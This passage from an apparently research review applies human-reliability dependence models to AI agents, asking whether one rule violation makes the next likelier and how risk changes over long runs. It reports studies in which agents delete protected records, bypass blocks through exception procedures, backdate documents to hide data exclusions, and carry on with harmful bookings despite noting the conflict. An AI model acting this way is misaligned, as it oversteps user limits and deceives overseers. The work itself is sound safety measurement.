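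The results for steps are also consistent with those for whole trials. If each trial in the example with two kinds of participant has 20 steps, and errors are independent within each person, the correlation between neighboring steps is only about 0.04, even though the ratio between trials is 4.2. A small difference in risk at each step adds up to a large difference over a trial.

### Can students stand in for operators?

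Ulrich and colleagues acknowledge that student interns have far less training than licensed operators. Following SPAR-H, they assume that such inexperience makes errors ten times as frequent, and so estimate that licensed operators would have made errors in about 2% of actions instead of the interns' 21%. This estimate doesn't show how training would affect dependence between errors. Training might weaken dependence by helping operators notice a mistake sooner and correct the misunderstanding behind it. But it could also strengthen dependence if the few errors trained operators still make come mainly from misunderstanding the situation.

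The scoring is also hard to relate to real accidents. Participants left out a prescribed reactor trip (an emergency shutdown) 48 times and performed it 25 times. Either many of them were confused, or the scoring was stricter than the task required. Ulrich and colleagues note that a task can succeed despite an error on one step, whereas a human failure event in a risk assessment means that the whole task failed.

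They suggest that a multiplier, such as the factor of four in their data, may be more credible than THERP's fixed values. The choice matters most for rare errors. If the overall error probability is 0.2 and an error is four times as likely after a failure as after a success, then a = 0.375, which is between moderate and high dependence. If the overall probability is 0.001, the same ratio gives a = 0.003 and a 0.4% chance of a second error, whereas THERP's low dependence gives 5.1%. An experiment in which a fifth of all actions are errors cannot show which rule holds when errors are rare.

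### Estimating the degree of dependence from counts

Yang and Park estimated a directly. Suppose that w participants fail one action and m of them also fail a later one. The observed probability of a second failure is m/w, and solving THERP's formula for a gives

a = (m/w − p)/(1 − p).

If the result is negative, they set it to zero.

Yang and Park used data from students who raised a simulated reactor's power from 2% to 50% on the Compact Nuclear Simulator, which is more complex than Rancor but simpler than a full control room. Professional operators had also used the simulator but made too few errors to analyze. Yang and Park selected eleven major actions from the startup procedure and took p to be 0.001, the standard SPAR-H value for an action.

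For example, 5 of 15 students failed Step 8.4, and one of those five also failed Step 8.7.1. The estimate is

a = (1/5 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.001) = 0.199, or about 20%.

The value of a would have been zero without that one student's second failure, and 40% if one more of the five had failed. A standard 95% confidence interval for one failure in five is 0.5% to 72%, which includes THERP's low, moderate and high levels.

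Yang and Park give estimates for eight example pairs of actions, ranging from 20% to 100%. They conclude that no single level can represent the dependence between actions, but chance could explain much of this variation. In each of these pairs, one or two students failed both actions. The eleven actions form 55 possible pairs, and any pair without a joint failure would have an estimate of zero.

The lower end of the range also follows from the small counts. When no more than five students fail the first action, the smallest estimate above zero is about 20%. Low dependence could not appear in such data even if it were the true level, because an estimate of 5% requires at least 20 students who failed the first action.

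### The borrowed error probability

Yang and Park borrowed p from SPAR-H because they assumed that earlier actions had already affected every failure rate in the experiment. But the value they borrowed, 0.001, is for ordinary operator performance, and the students failed the first action in these pairs 6% to 33% of the time. If p is too low, the formula attributes ordinary student errors to dependence.

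Steps 4.1 and 8.4 show how much this matters. Two of 15 students failed both steps, and a quarter of the students failed Step 4.1, apparently 4 of 16. Yang and Park divided 2/15 by 4/16 to get a = 53%, although two failures among four students would give 50%. A third of the students failed Step 8.4 overall, and using that rate as p reduces the estimate to 30%. The 30% estimate may be too low, because the overall rate includes any effect of dependence.

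A better comparison would be with the students who succeeded on Step 4.1. If all four who failed it were among the 15, then 2 of those 4 (50%) also failed Step 8.4, compared with 3 of the other 11 (27%). If the steps were independent, at least two students would fail both about 41% of the time.

### Which actions seemed most dependent

Yang and Park then used a regression to test whether six features of a pair predicted its estimated a. They recorded whether the two actions were the same or different on each feature. The table shows the change in a, in percentage points, when the actions differed on that feature.

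| Feature | Change in a when different | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the display | −26 | Yes |
| Page of the procedure | −6 | No |
| Cognitive activity | +28 | Yes |
| Type of task | −40 | Yes |
| Type of component | +9 | No |
| Type of error | −22 | Yes |

The result for the area of the display agrees with THERP's advice to assume more dependence between tasks that are close together. Unexpectedly, dependence was higher between tasks that involved different cognitive activities, such as diagnosing a problem and then acting on it. Yang and Park suggest that such pairs may be successive stages of one task.

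The regression explains 36.5% of the variation in the estimates. Judging from its reported significance levels, it covered about 47 pairs. Many of these pairs share the same students and actions, so they are not independent observations, and the significance levels are probably too favorable. For Steps 8.4 and 8.7.1, which differ only in the area of the display, the regression predicts 68%, while the direct estimate was 20%.

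The two pairs with estimates of 100% were consecutive substeps that matched on all six features. An analyst following THERP's guidelines would also expect strong dependence in these pairs. However, both estimates come from at most three students.

### Reports from real plants

Incident reports cover experienced staff doing real work. Samanta and Mitra used plant reports in 1981 and estimated the dependence factor k at 0.20 to 0.40, which is between moderate and high dependence. Ulrich and colleagues later called their analysis the first of its kind, which may be true only for data on individual steps.

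The estimate of 0.20 for two-unit systems is based on eleven double errors, far more than any of Yang and Park's example pairs has. It is also less sensitive to the assumed error probability, since a value much smaller than their 0.01 would raise k only from 0.20 to about 0.21.

Their method is less reliable when dependence is near zero. On invented data for a three-unit system with almost no dependence, it gave k = 0.06, slightly above THERP's low level. The reports also largely omit errors that technicians corrected immediately. If technicians correct single errors more often than repeated ones, estimates based on the reports will overstate dependence. Differences between technicians, plants and procedures could also raise k, because the reports pool them all.

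*Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA* (Whaley, Boring and colleagues, 2007) describes a later attempt to use event reports. HERA is a database in which analysts break each event into separate human actions and equipment failures. Whaley and colleagues found that reports often leave out steps that were unimportant for safety, which can hide a connection between two errors. HERA's analysts therefore record whether and how one error made another more likely, but do not assign a number to the effect.

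Several of their analyses linked errors that were years apart, often because staff shared a way of thinking or an organizational culture. Errors can also be dependent when unrelated actions come between them. THERP's assumption that only the immediately preceding task matters excludes both patterns. But these links are analysts' judgments about events that had already gone wrong. A researcher estimating a would also need to know how often people made the first error and then did the next task correctly, and those cases may never have led to a report.

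### Introducing errors deliberately

Ulrich and colleagues planned three further studies. In the first, student operators would use Rancor while the researchers induced errors. The second would repeat this with licensed operators at a nuclear plant. The third would use a simple, repetitive task outside the nuclear field, with hundreds of trials so that errors would occur naturally. A web search found no published results from any of them.

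Inducing errors could solve the problem of differences between people. If researchers randomly chose which participants to lead into an error, the two groups would be equally skilled on average, and a difference in later performance would come from the error or from the way the researchers induced it. Ulrich and colleagues warn of the second possibility, because forcing an error may introduce a shared condition. For example, a participant who makes an error by following a deliberately altered instruction may stop trusting the rest of the procedure. To check for this, the researchers could give another group the same altered instruction but correct its effect before it caused an error.

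An induced error may also affect people differently than a mistake of their own. It can leave the reactor in an unfamiliar state and use up time, but the participant may never realize anything went wrong. Such an experiment could miss the anxiety or extra care that Swain and Guttmann expected after someone noticed a failure.

### How well the evidence supports the five values

The plant reports give some reason to reject zero dependence for repeated testing and calibration. Errors on several channels were much more common than they would be if errors were independent, and the estimates of k are between THERP's moderate and high levels. This supports the general size of the correction for one kind of work, but does not show whether the first error caused the second. The student data do not make the values more precise, and no study has tested the values across the range of tasks analysts apply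 them to.

A researcher would need to observe about 60 first errors to have an 80% chance of distinguishing low from moderate dependence at the 5% significance level. That would take about 6,000 attempts if people fail the first task 1 time in 100, and about 60,000 if they fail 1 time in 1,000. Until someone collects that much data, the values of 5%, 15% and 50% remain Swain and Guttmann's judgments, and an analyst who chooses among them for a particular pair of tasks adds their own.

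## Does an agent's earlier violation raise the chance of its next one?

The studies of human operators could not separate the effect of an error from differences between operators. Agents allow a better test, in which a researcher saves a run at a chosen step, copies it, edits an earlier violation out of some copies, and lets all of them continue. The copies share the same model, task and instructions, so with enough copies, a consistent difference in later violations between the edited and unedited ones must come from the edit. In the earlier example with two types of run, this test would correctly find no direct dependence, because the agent's misreading of the rule would remain in every copy.

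### Copying a run and editing one step

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) propose this test as a standard for any claim that an agent failed because of its history. They distinguish the record the agent sees from the state of its environment. If an agent deletes a table at step 250 of the database migration, the command stays in its context and the table is missing from the database. A researcher can edit the context, the database, or both.

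| Agent's record | Database | What a comparison with the unedited copy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless command in place of the deletion | Table still missing | Effect of seeing the violation |
| Deletion still visible | Table restored | Effect of the damage |
| Harmless command in place of the deletion | Table restored | Both effects together |

The edits in the first two rows create situations that would not arise naturally, such as a missing table that the record doesn't explain. Such damage can greatly affect an agent's later work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct state each time, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work.

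The researcher also has to choose a replacement for the violation. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) recommends letting the agent choose again at that step, since removing a step puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that, because a model's choices vary, a single pair of continuations cannot establish what one action caused. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses five continuations for each version. It also includes a placebo that replays the agent's original action from the same point, to account for any effect of the restart.

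Copies can also differ from the original run in ways that are hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved alike, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. An investigator should therefore compare the copies with the original run and with each other.

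### Three harmful actions and a free choice

A simpler version of the test changes only a short written history. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) introduces HistoryAnchor-100, a benchmark of 100 scenarios in ten fields, including healthcare, finance and academic integrity. Each scenario lists three harmful actions as past decisions, then offers the model two safe and two harmful options. In one, a student has joined a chat to get leaked exam material, paid for it and used it to plan revision. The model can tell the instructor, ask the integrity office for a ruling, quietly keep using the material, or share answers with allies.

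Under a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose a harmful option. Rodríguez Salgado then added one sentence to tell the models that their behavior must stay consistent with the strategy in the prior history. The same four models then chose a harmful option in 91–98% of scenarios. The added sentence had little effect when the history was safe, since all 17 models tested then chose a harmful option at most 8% of the time.

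Yang and Park's formula converts these results into a degree of dependence, a = (P − p)/(1 − p), where P is the rate of harmful choices after a harmful history and p is the rate after a safe one. This application of the formula is new to this report.

Under the neutral prompt, P was zero for these four models, so the estimate of a is zero whatever the value of p. A true rate of up to about 3% could still produce no harmful choices in 100 scenarios, so a could be as high as 0.03. With the added sentence, the estimates for the four models range from (0.91 − 0.07)/(1 − 0.07) = 0.90 to 0.98.

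The same model can therefore be close to either end of THERP's scale, depending on one sentence in its instructions. THERP's guidelines for choosing a level would not reveal this, because they lead to the same level under both prompts. An operator could easily write a similar sentence for an innocent reason, such as keeping an agent from changing its method halfway through a migration.

The figure of 0.90 is uncertain because Opus 4.7 chose a harmful option 91% of the time in the main experiment, but only about 70% in a second experiment with what appears to be the same condition. Using the second rate would lower a to about 0.7. The model gave one answer per scenario in each experiment, with its reasoning switched off.

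Even with the added sentence, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a harmful option only 14% of the time and GPT-5.4 nano only 7%. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one 76% of the time even under the neutral prompt. This fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado changed the order of the options, so some of the effect came from a preference for certain positions in the list. We don't know how much of the rest is dependence, because he tested safe histories only with the added sentence. With that sentence present, changing the order moved the rates of the five models he checked by at most 7 percentage points.

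### How many violations it takes

Rodríguez Salgado also varied how many of the three past actions were harmful, keeping the added sentence in the prompt. One harmful action raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate of harmful choices from 4% to 100%. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, a large rise took more harmful actions, as the table shows. The table's two middle columns are predictions fitted to Sonnet's rate after one harmful action, assuming p is zero.

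| Harmful actions before the choice | Sonnet 4.6 | THERP's prediction | Samanta and Mitra's prediction | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 44% | at most 3% |
| 2 | 98% | 44% | 69% | 76% |
| 3 | at least 95% | 44% | 82% | at least 95% |

THERP's prediction stays at 44%, and the prediction from Samanta and Mitra's model rises too slowly. That model does even worse for GPT-5.5. Given a rate of 3% after one harmful action, it predicts about 6% after two, but the actual rate is 76%.

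These models seem to have a threshold. The added sentence tells the model to follow a strategy, and a harmful action may look like an exception rather than a strategy until a second one follows it. A developer who tested such an agent with a single earlier violation would conclude that there was almost no dependence.

### Errors in a model's own record

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary errors over many more steps. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong.

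Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen proportion of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model became, an effect they call self-conditioning. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length alone.

Using a larger model reduced the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell as the proportion of errors in the history rose. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context reduced this effect, while telling models to check their earlier answers did not reliably help.

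The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, and their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for task success makes these models less likely to continue patterns in their context. The models' reasoning also did not refer back to earlier answers, and the software removed old reasoning from the context.

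It is not clear whether the effect persists in newer models. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites the finding that reasoning removes the effect, but it uses models from the same Qwen3 family. A brief web search found no repetition of the experiment on frontier models released in 2026.

The experiment varied the proportion of errors in a long history, so it cannot be used to estimate a for a single error. Adding numbers incorrectly also differs from breaking a rule. To see whether the effect occurs in realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures in GAIA, 48% in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop. These estimates rest on descriptions of agents that kept repeating mistakes, and a shared cause could also explain the repetition.

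### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each agent to maximize profit, while stakeholders sent messages pressing it to invest in environmentally friendly companies instead. All the newer models stuck to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps, but GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, did not.

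The researchers then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after 30 steps of a run in which it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. Reasoning had solved the problem in the arithmetic task, but in this experiment it only helped.

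The models inherited a portfolio as well as a record. In a related experiment, where the goal changed partway through, many models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the environmental stocks they already held. The researchers counted this as continuing drift. Similarly, an agent might stop deleting tables but not restore the missing ones. Under the definition of a violation used for the migration, however, that agent would have stopped breaking the rule.

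All the takeovers in the main experiment started from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the results may depend on its details. They also depend on the task. When the researchers repeated the experiment with agents that ordered patients in an emergency room queue, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over.

Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own history by having an agent pursue profit for 15 steps and then changing the system prompt to tell it to minimize emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT and Gemini models switched. None of the earlier actions broke a rule at the time, so past behavior can persist whether or not it was wrong.

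### What could link one violation to the next

An agent may repeat a violation because it imitates its own earlier behavior. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning occurs because language models are trained to predict likely continuations of a text. If so, an agent should imitate its good behavior just as readily. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment on repeated social dilemmas in which Liu and colleagues replaced rounds in an 80-round history with cooperative ones. One model's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, though weaker models changed less.

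An agent might instead infer from an earlier violation that the rule does not apply, especially if nobody objected. None of these experiments isolates that inference, but agents do find ways around rules they have read. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) studied persistent agents in simulated workplaces. In 87 of the 98 violations the researchers examined closely, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Agents usually justified the violation by citing the user's goal. Many used a procedure meant for exceptions after finding the normal one blocked. One did so after noting that the exception was for re-sending payments the bank had returned. If nobody objects, such an agent has a precedent in its record when the next payment is due. A researcher could test for this inference by leaving the violation in every copy of the record and adding an objection from the user to half of them.

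An agent can also keep acting on a conclusion after the facts have changed. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave small models a set of files and a rule against moving locked ones. Background events changed the locks during the run, and the agent had to work out each file's current state. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked just before an event locked it. Without reasoning at that step, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases if its note remained in the context and in 10 if the researchers had removed the note. With reasoning and the note present, it moved the file in 21 cases. The note was not a violation, but a mistaken belief that led an agent to make one forbidden deletion could persist in the same way and lead to another.

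The agent may also be defending its earlier work. In people, this resembles escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a failing course of action. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) lists a sense of personal responsibility for the original choice as one explanation. In one HistoryAnchor scenario, a graduate student has discarded inconvenient survey responses and the advisor asks for the raw data. With the consistency sentence, 13 of 17 models did not hand it over, and nine of these chose to backdate a document so that the exclusions would look planned. Backdating was a new kind of wrongdoing that covered up the old, so these nine models were not merely repeating earlier actions. However, they may have been obeying the instruction to be consistent rather than protecting work they regarded as their own.

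Researchers could separate these explanations by attributing the same violation to a different agent. Imitation should continue, but an agent that defends its own work should become more willing to correct it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a similar experiment by Chen and colleagues on mathematics and logic problems. Models were more likely to point out a wrong claim when the identical words appeared to come from a user or a tool instead of from their own reasoning, by 23 to 93 percentage points. (A related question, whether agents copy violations they see other agents commit, concerns dependence between agents.)

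Dependence could also be negative if an agent notices its violation and takes more care. The zero rates under HistoryAnchor's neutral prompt are compatible with negative dependence but cannot demonstrate it, because the rates after a safe history may also have been zero.

Agents do not always correct a problem they have noticed. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that use websites on a person's behalf, for example to book a medical scan that would be dangerous for someone with a pacemaker. Each of several models wrote down the conflict and went ahead anyway in at least half of its harmful runs, and one did so in over 80%. Asking the agent for a judgment first reduced harmful confirmations by only 5 percentage points without reasoning and 12 with it. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), reports that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. An error message or a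 user's complaint may therefore do more to prevent a second violation than the agent's own review of its record.

### Forced histories and natural ones

A forced history, in which a violation is inserted into an ordinary run, can show how that violation affects the agent's next choice, but it leaves out what would have led the agent to commit it. A model that almost never breaks a rule under ordinary conditions will do so mainly when something is unusual, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mislabeled file, and the same condition may lead to a second violation. A forced history therefore isolates direct dependence but may greatly underestimate how often violations follow one another in real logs.

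Some evidence suggests that shared conditions matter in natural runs. *BABA-Bench* (2026) repeatedly ran agents that act for patients in simulated worlds. In 256 combinations of a model and a world, the agent broke a permission rule at least once, and in 68% of those combinations it did so in two or more runs. Separate runs do not share a history, so a violation in one cannot have caused a violation in another. Something about the model or the world probably caused the repeated violations. This does not rule out direct dependence within a run, which *BABA-Bench* did not test.

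The agent may also recognize that a history is not its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted misaligned actions into models' earlier turns and then asked the models whether they had written them. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of cases. This figure may partly reflect a reluctance to admit to bad behavior, which the study could not rule out because it had no genuine misaligned runs for comparison. In a separate test on harmless preferences, the same model never disowned its own answers.

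Models rarely mentioned such tampering unless asked, but they often returned to their usual behavior anyway. A forced history could therefore understate dependence if an agent would be more willing to continue a violation it had really committed. Style and formatting also affected whether models recognized an insertion. Wang and colleagues found that one testing program had added hidden tags to some messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue.

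Forced histories are often short summaries that omit the reasoning behind each action. The omission matters because Mouseli and Moayedi found that agents acted on reasoning they were given even when it contradicted the events in their own history. An agent that wrote "this is only a test copy" before choosing to delete something may be much more likely to delete again than one whose history shows only the delete command.

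Naturally occurring logs avoid these problems only if the violations in them also occurred naturally. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides 430 risky runs containing 978 risky steps, more than two per run. But 400 of these runs are synthetic, with one to three problems inserted in each, so the clustering can't show how one violation leads to another.

None of the experiments described here removes a rule violation that the same agent committed on its own. To do this for the database migration, a developer would collect deletions the agent made on its own, restore each run to the step just before the deletion, and continue it once with the deletion and once with a harmless action in its place. Suppose 10% of the copies with the deletion break the rule again within 50 steps, and 4% of the edited copies break it in the same period. The developer would need about 280 of the original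 violations to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If violations occur independently at 1 in 1,000 steps, about 700 runs of 500 steps would supply them.

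## Does an agent's risk rise or fall as a run goes on?

If one violation makes another more likely, an operator still needs to know when the first is likely to come, which depends on how the hazard of a violation changes during a run. Researchers have much more data on agents failing tasks than on agents breaking rules, and either can happen without the other. An agent that gives up on a blocked task fails it without breaking any rule, while one that bypasses the block completes the task but commits a violation. Researchers can therefore use task data to identify plausible hazard curves, but not to determine which one violations follow.

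### From a constant rate to a falling one

Ord replaced his constant hazard rate with a falling one because a new analysis fitted Weibull curves to METR's results. The shape parameter κ was below 1 for every model, which means the hazard fell over time. It was mostly around 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard overall but much the same κ.

The table shows what these shapes imply for three performers who all complete half of their one-hour tasks.

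| Task length | κ = 1 (constant rate) | κ = 0.6 (typical agent) | κ = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |

A falling hazard raises the chance of success on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. The last row should not be taken literally, since no realistic task lasts a tenth of a second. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and the Weibull's estimate of the task length for 99% success is a twentieth of METR's. Ord considers the 99% length deeply uncertain. The two curves agree in the middle of the range but differ most where failures are rare, which is a problem for anyone interested in rare failures.

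### How rising hazards can produce a falling curve

In METR's data each task has one length, so a curve of success against length compares different tasks. Suppose an agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. A constant hazard shared by all tasks would give 25% for two-hour tasks, so the hazard seems to fall. The table shows three ways to get these two success rates. In the last two columns, half the tasks of each length are easy and half are hard.

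| | All tasks alike, falling hazard | Easy or hard, constant hazard | Easy or hard, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing in the first hour | 50% | 10% or 90% | 1% or 99% |
| Chance of failing in the second hour, if the first went well | 18% | 10% or 90% | 17% or 100% |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on two-hour tasks | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Chance that two attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed | 25% | 41% | 49% |

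As in the earlier example of misread runs, runs on the riskiest tasks tend to drop out first, so the average hazard among the remaining runs can fall even when the hazard within every task is constant or rising.

Zhao proves a general version of this. If tasks can differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with shape κ across tasks is compatible with any within-task shape of at least κ. A fitted κ of 0.6 therefore rules out only within-task shapes below 0.6, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising.

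Repeated runs provide some of the missing information, as the last row of the table shows. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task expose the agent to the same total hazard as one attempt at an equally difficult two-hour task. The chance of succeeding twice should then equal the success rate on two-hour tasks, here 41%. A higher chance suggests that the hazard rises during a run, and a lower chance suggests that it falls.

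METR ran most tasks several times, so Zhao could apply this comparison to its data. None of the main analyses gave evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. In METR's newer release, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models. But when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, none of the ten gave a clear result. Runs that METR launched together may also share a fault. Their outcomes would then match more often than task difficulty explains, which would look like a rising hazard.

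### The same steps in a longer task

Even repeated runs reveal the hazard within a task only if the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data are a poor test of this assumption because no task in them comes in two lengths. Zhao tested it with arithmetic. At each step, a model had to multiply the previous result by a number from one list and add a number from another. A 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task.

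The first model was Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons before answering. It attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task had 48. Three other comparisons gave gaps of 14, 13 and 9.5 percentage points. In one of them, the chance of an error in steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued.

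Most of the drop in accuracy came from the longer input. A longer task needs longer lists of numbers, so Zhao also gave the model the long lists but asked for only 24 results. In the comparison with a total gap of 9.5 points, the longer lists alone lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, though they added only 144 tokens. Another difference between the prompts partly offset this loss. Asking for 48 results instead of 24 had little effect.

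Twenty-four steps were too easy for the second model, gpt-oss-20b, so Zhao compared tasks of 48 and 96 steps. Accuracy on the shared first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the longer task. Longer lists accounted for about half of this gap. Another 11 points came from asking for more results, a change that also removed a sentence from the instructions. Some of the longer runs gave no readable answer and were counted as failures. Even if all of these had been correct on the first 48 steps, the gap would have been at least 23 points.

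The hazard at step 20 may depend on how long the task is. In a database migration, for example, an agent that has to move 80 tables reads a longer description of the database than one that has to move five. A developer who tests the small migration cannot assume that the early steps of the large one are equally safe.

The arithmetic runs also show a rising hazard within a task of fixed length. If the hazard on a problem never rises, a model should get all 48 steps right at least as often as two separate runs both get the first 24 right. Qwen3-8B fell short of this by 50 to 63 percentage points, and gpt-oss-20b fell short by 13 points over 96 steps, so the hazard must have risen on at least some of the problems. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and presented the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. An agent's operator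 could do the same only by checking the intermediate result first.

This is the clearest evidence of something like wear-out, but it comes from two fairly small models doing arithmetic, with no tools and no prohibition they could break.

### Prohibitions in a long conversation

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested rule-following directly, in 4,416 trials on 12 models. Each model helped investigate a simulated software fault. On its second turn, it read a policy with eight rules about the form of its answers. Five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points, and three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response. At a chosen turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a long report, and a program checked it against all eight rules.

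Compliance with the ban on bullet points changed as follows in the four models for which Gamage recorded each rule separately.

| Turn of the report | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 60% | 77% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 37% | 43% | 100% |
| 13 | 37% | 30% | 43% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 27% | 60% | 100% |
| 20 | 27% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 10% | 63% | 100% |

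Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time. In the study's best-known result, compliance fell from 73% to 33% for prohibitions but stayed at 100% for required actions. That result comes from comparing these two rules in this one model.

The other rules fit the title less well. All four models obeyed the bans on the first person and on the word "however" at least 90% of the time at every depth. Qwen 3.5 added a required closing tag to fewer than half of its reports, and Nemotron's compliance with the incident-number rule rose from 37% at turn 5 to 100% at turn 25. Of all 12 models, seven broke at least one rule in a larger share of reports at turn 25 than at turn 5, three in a smaller share and two in the same share.

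The study's labels are the reverse of THERP's. Gamage calls a prohibition an "omission constraint" because the model obeys it by leaving something out, but in THERP, breaking a prohibition is an error of commission. An analyst who copied the labels would apply THERP's advice on omissions to the wrong rules.

These percentages are also not hazards, because a model that used bullet points at turn 16 may have been using them since turn 3. Any earlier bullet points were still in its context and may have encouraged more, as earlier violations did in some of the experiments with forced histories. Gamage acknowledges this and suggests repeating the late tests with a clean history.

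Turn number may not be the right measure of a run's age either. In a regression, the amount of text in the context predicted failures, and adding the turn number did not improve the prediction. When Gamage gave the models descriptions of 20 extra tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 fell from 73% to 50% for Mistral and from 60% to 10% for Qwen. An agent with many tools can thus start a run in the state that another reaches after 25 turns. But the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation, because in the two models that also received neutral descriptions of similar length, those reduced compliance much less than the realistic ones did.

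### Safety rules from many turns earlier

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests rules that are more serious to break than a ban on bullet points. In one of its 103 scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. The user later asks the agent to resume the job. In some versions, 56 to 160 turns of harmless conversation, about 6,000 tokens in total, separate the two requests. In some, the user repeats the rule.

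| GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule | Short history | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| Rule repeated when the task resumes | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Rule stated only earlier | 1.0% | 12.4% |

Four other large models broke the rule in 9–10% of cases after a long history, but in at most 3% when the user repeated the rule. Length did little harm by itself, but the risk rose when the agent had to recall a rule from far back in the conversation. An operator could therefore remove most of the risk by repeating the rule, without restarting the agent. The study tested only two lengths, so it can't show whether the risk climbs steadily or jumps at some point.

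Shen and colleagues measure exposure by counting opportunities to break a rule rather than turns. They prove that if every opportunity carries a risk of at least ε, the chance of a violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, even if the outcomes depend on one another. If the migration has 60 such opportunities and ε is 1 in 1,000, this minimum is 5.8%. It would be 33% if all 400 steps were opportunities. The 12.4% for GPT-5.5 can't be used as ε because it is an average over scenarios, some of which may carry almost no risk.

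Counting opportunities also keeps a late cluster of risky commands from looking like wear-out.

Pressure to finish could also raise the risk late in a run. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four models tasks that they could not complete within the rules. One task was to shrink a set of records below a size limit when the only way was to delete records under a legal hold. The models broke a rule in 29.2% of runs, and in 58.3% when the software told them to see the task through and repeated the message up to six times if they tried to stop early. For the one commercial model, the rate was zero without these messages and 27.1% with them.

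Lee and colleagues do not report the step at which violations occurred. But an agent often discovers that it is blocked only after trying the permitted options, so such violations would tend to come late in a run. In a pooled log they would look like wear-out, where risk rises with time, although the cause is a blocked task and an instruction not to give up.

### Twenty chances to stop waiting

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) is the largest study of timing, with 84,540 runs of eight models. It adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or get two by waiting. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waited or claimed the smaller reward, which ended the run. The rules allowed a claim at any step, so claiming was not a violation, but the study is relevant because it recorded when each claim happened.

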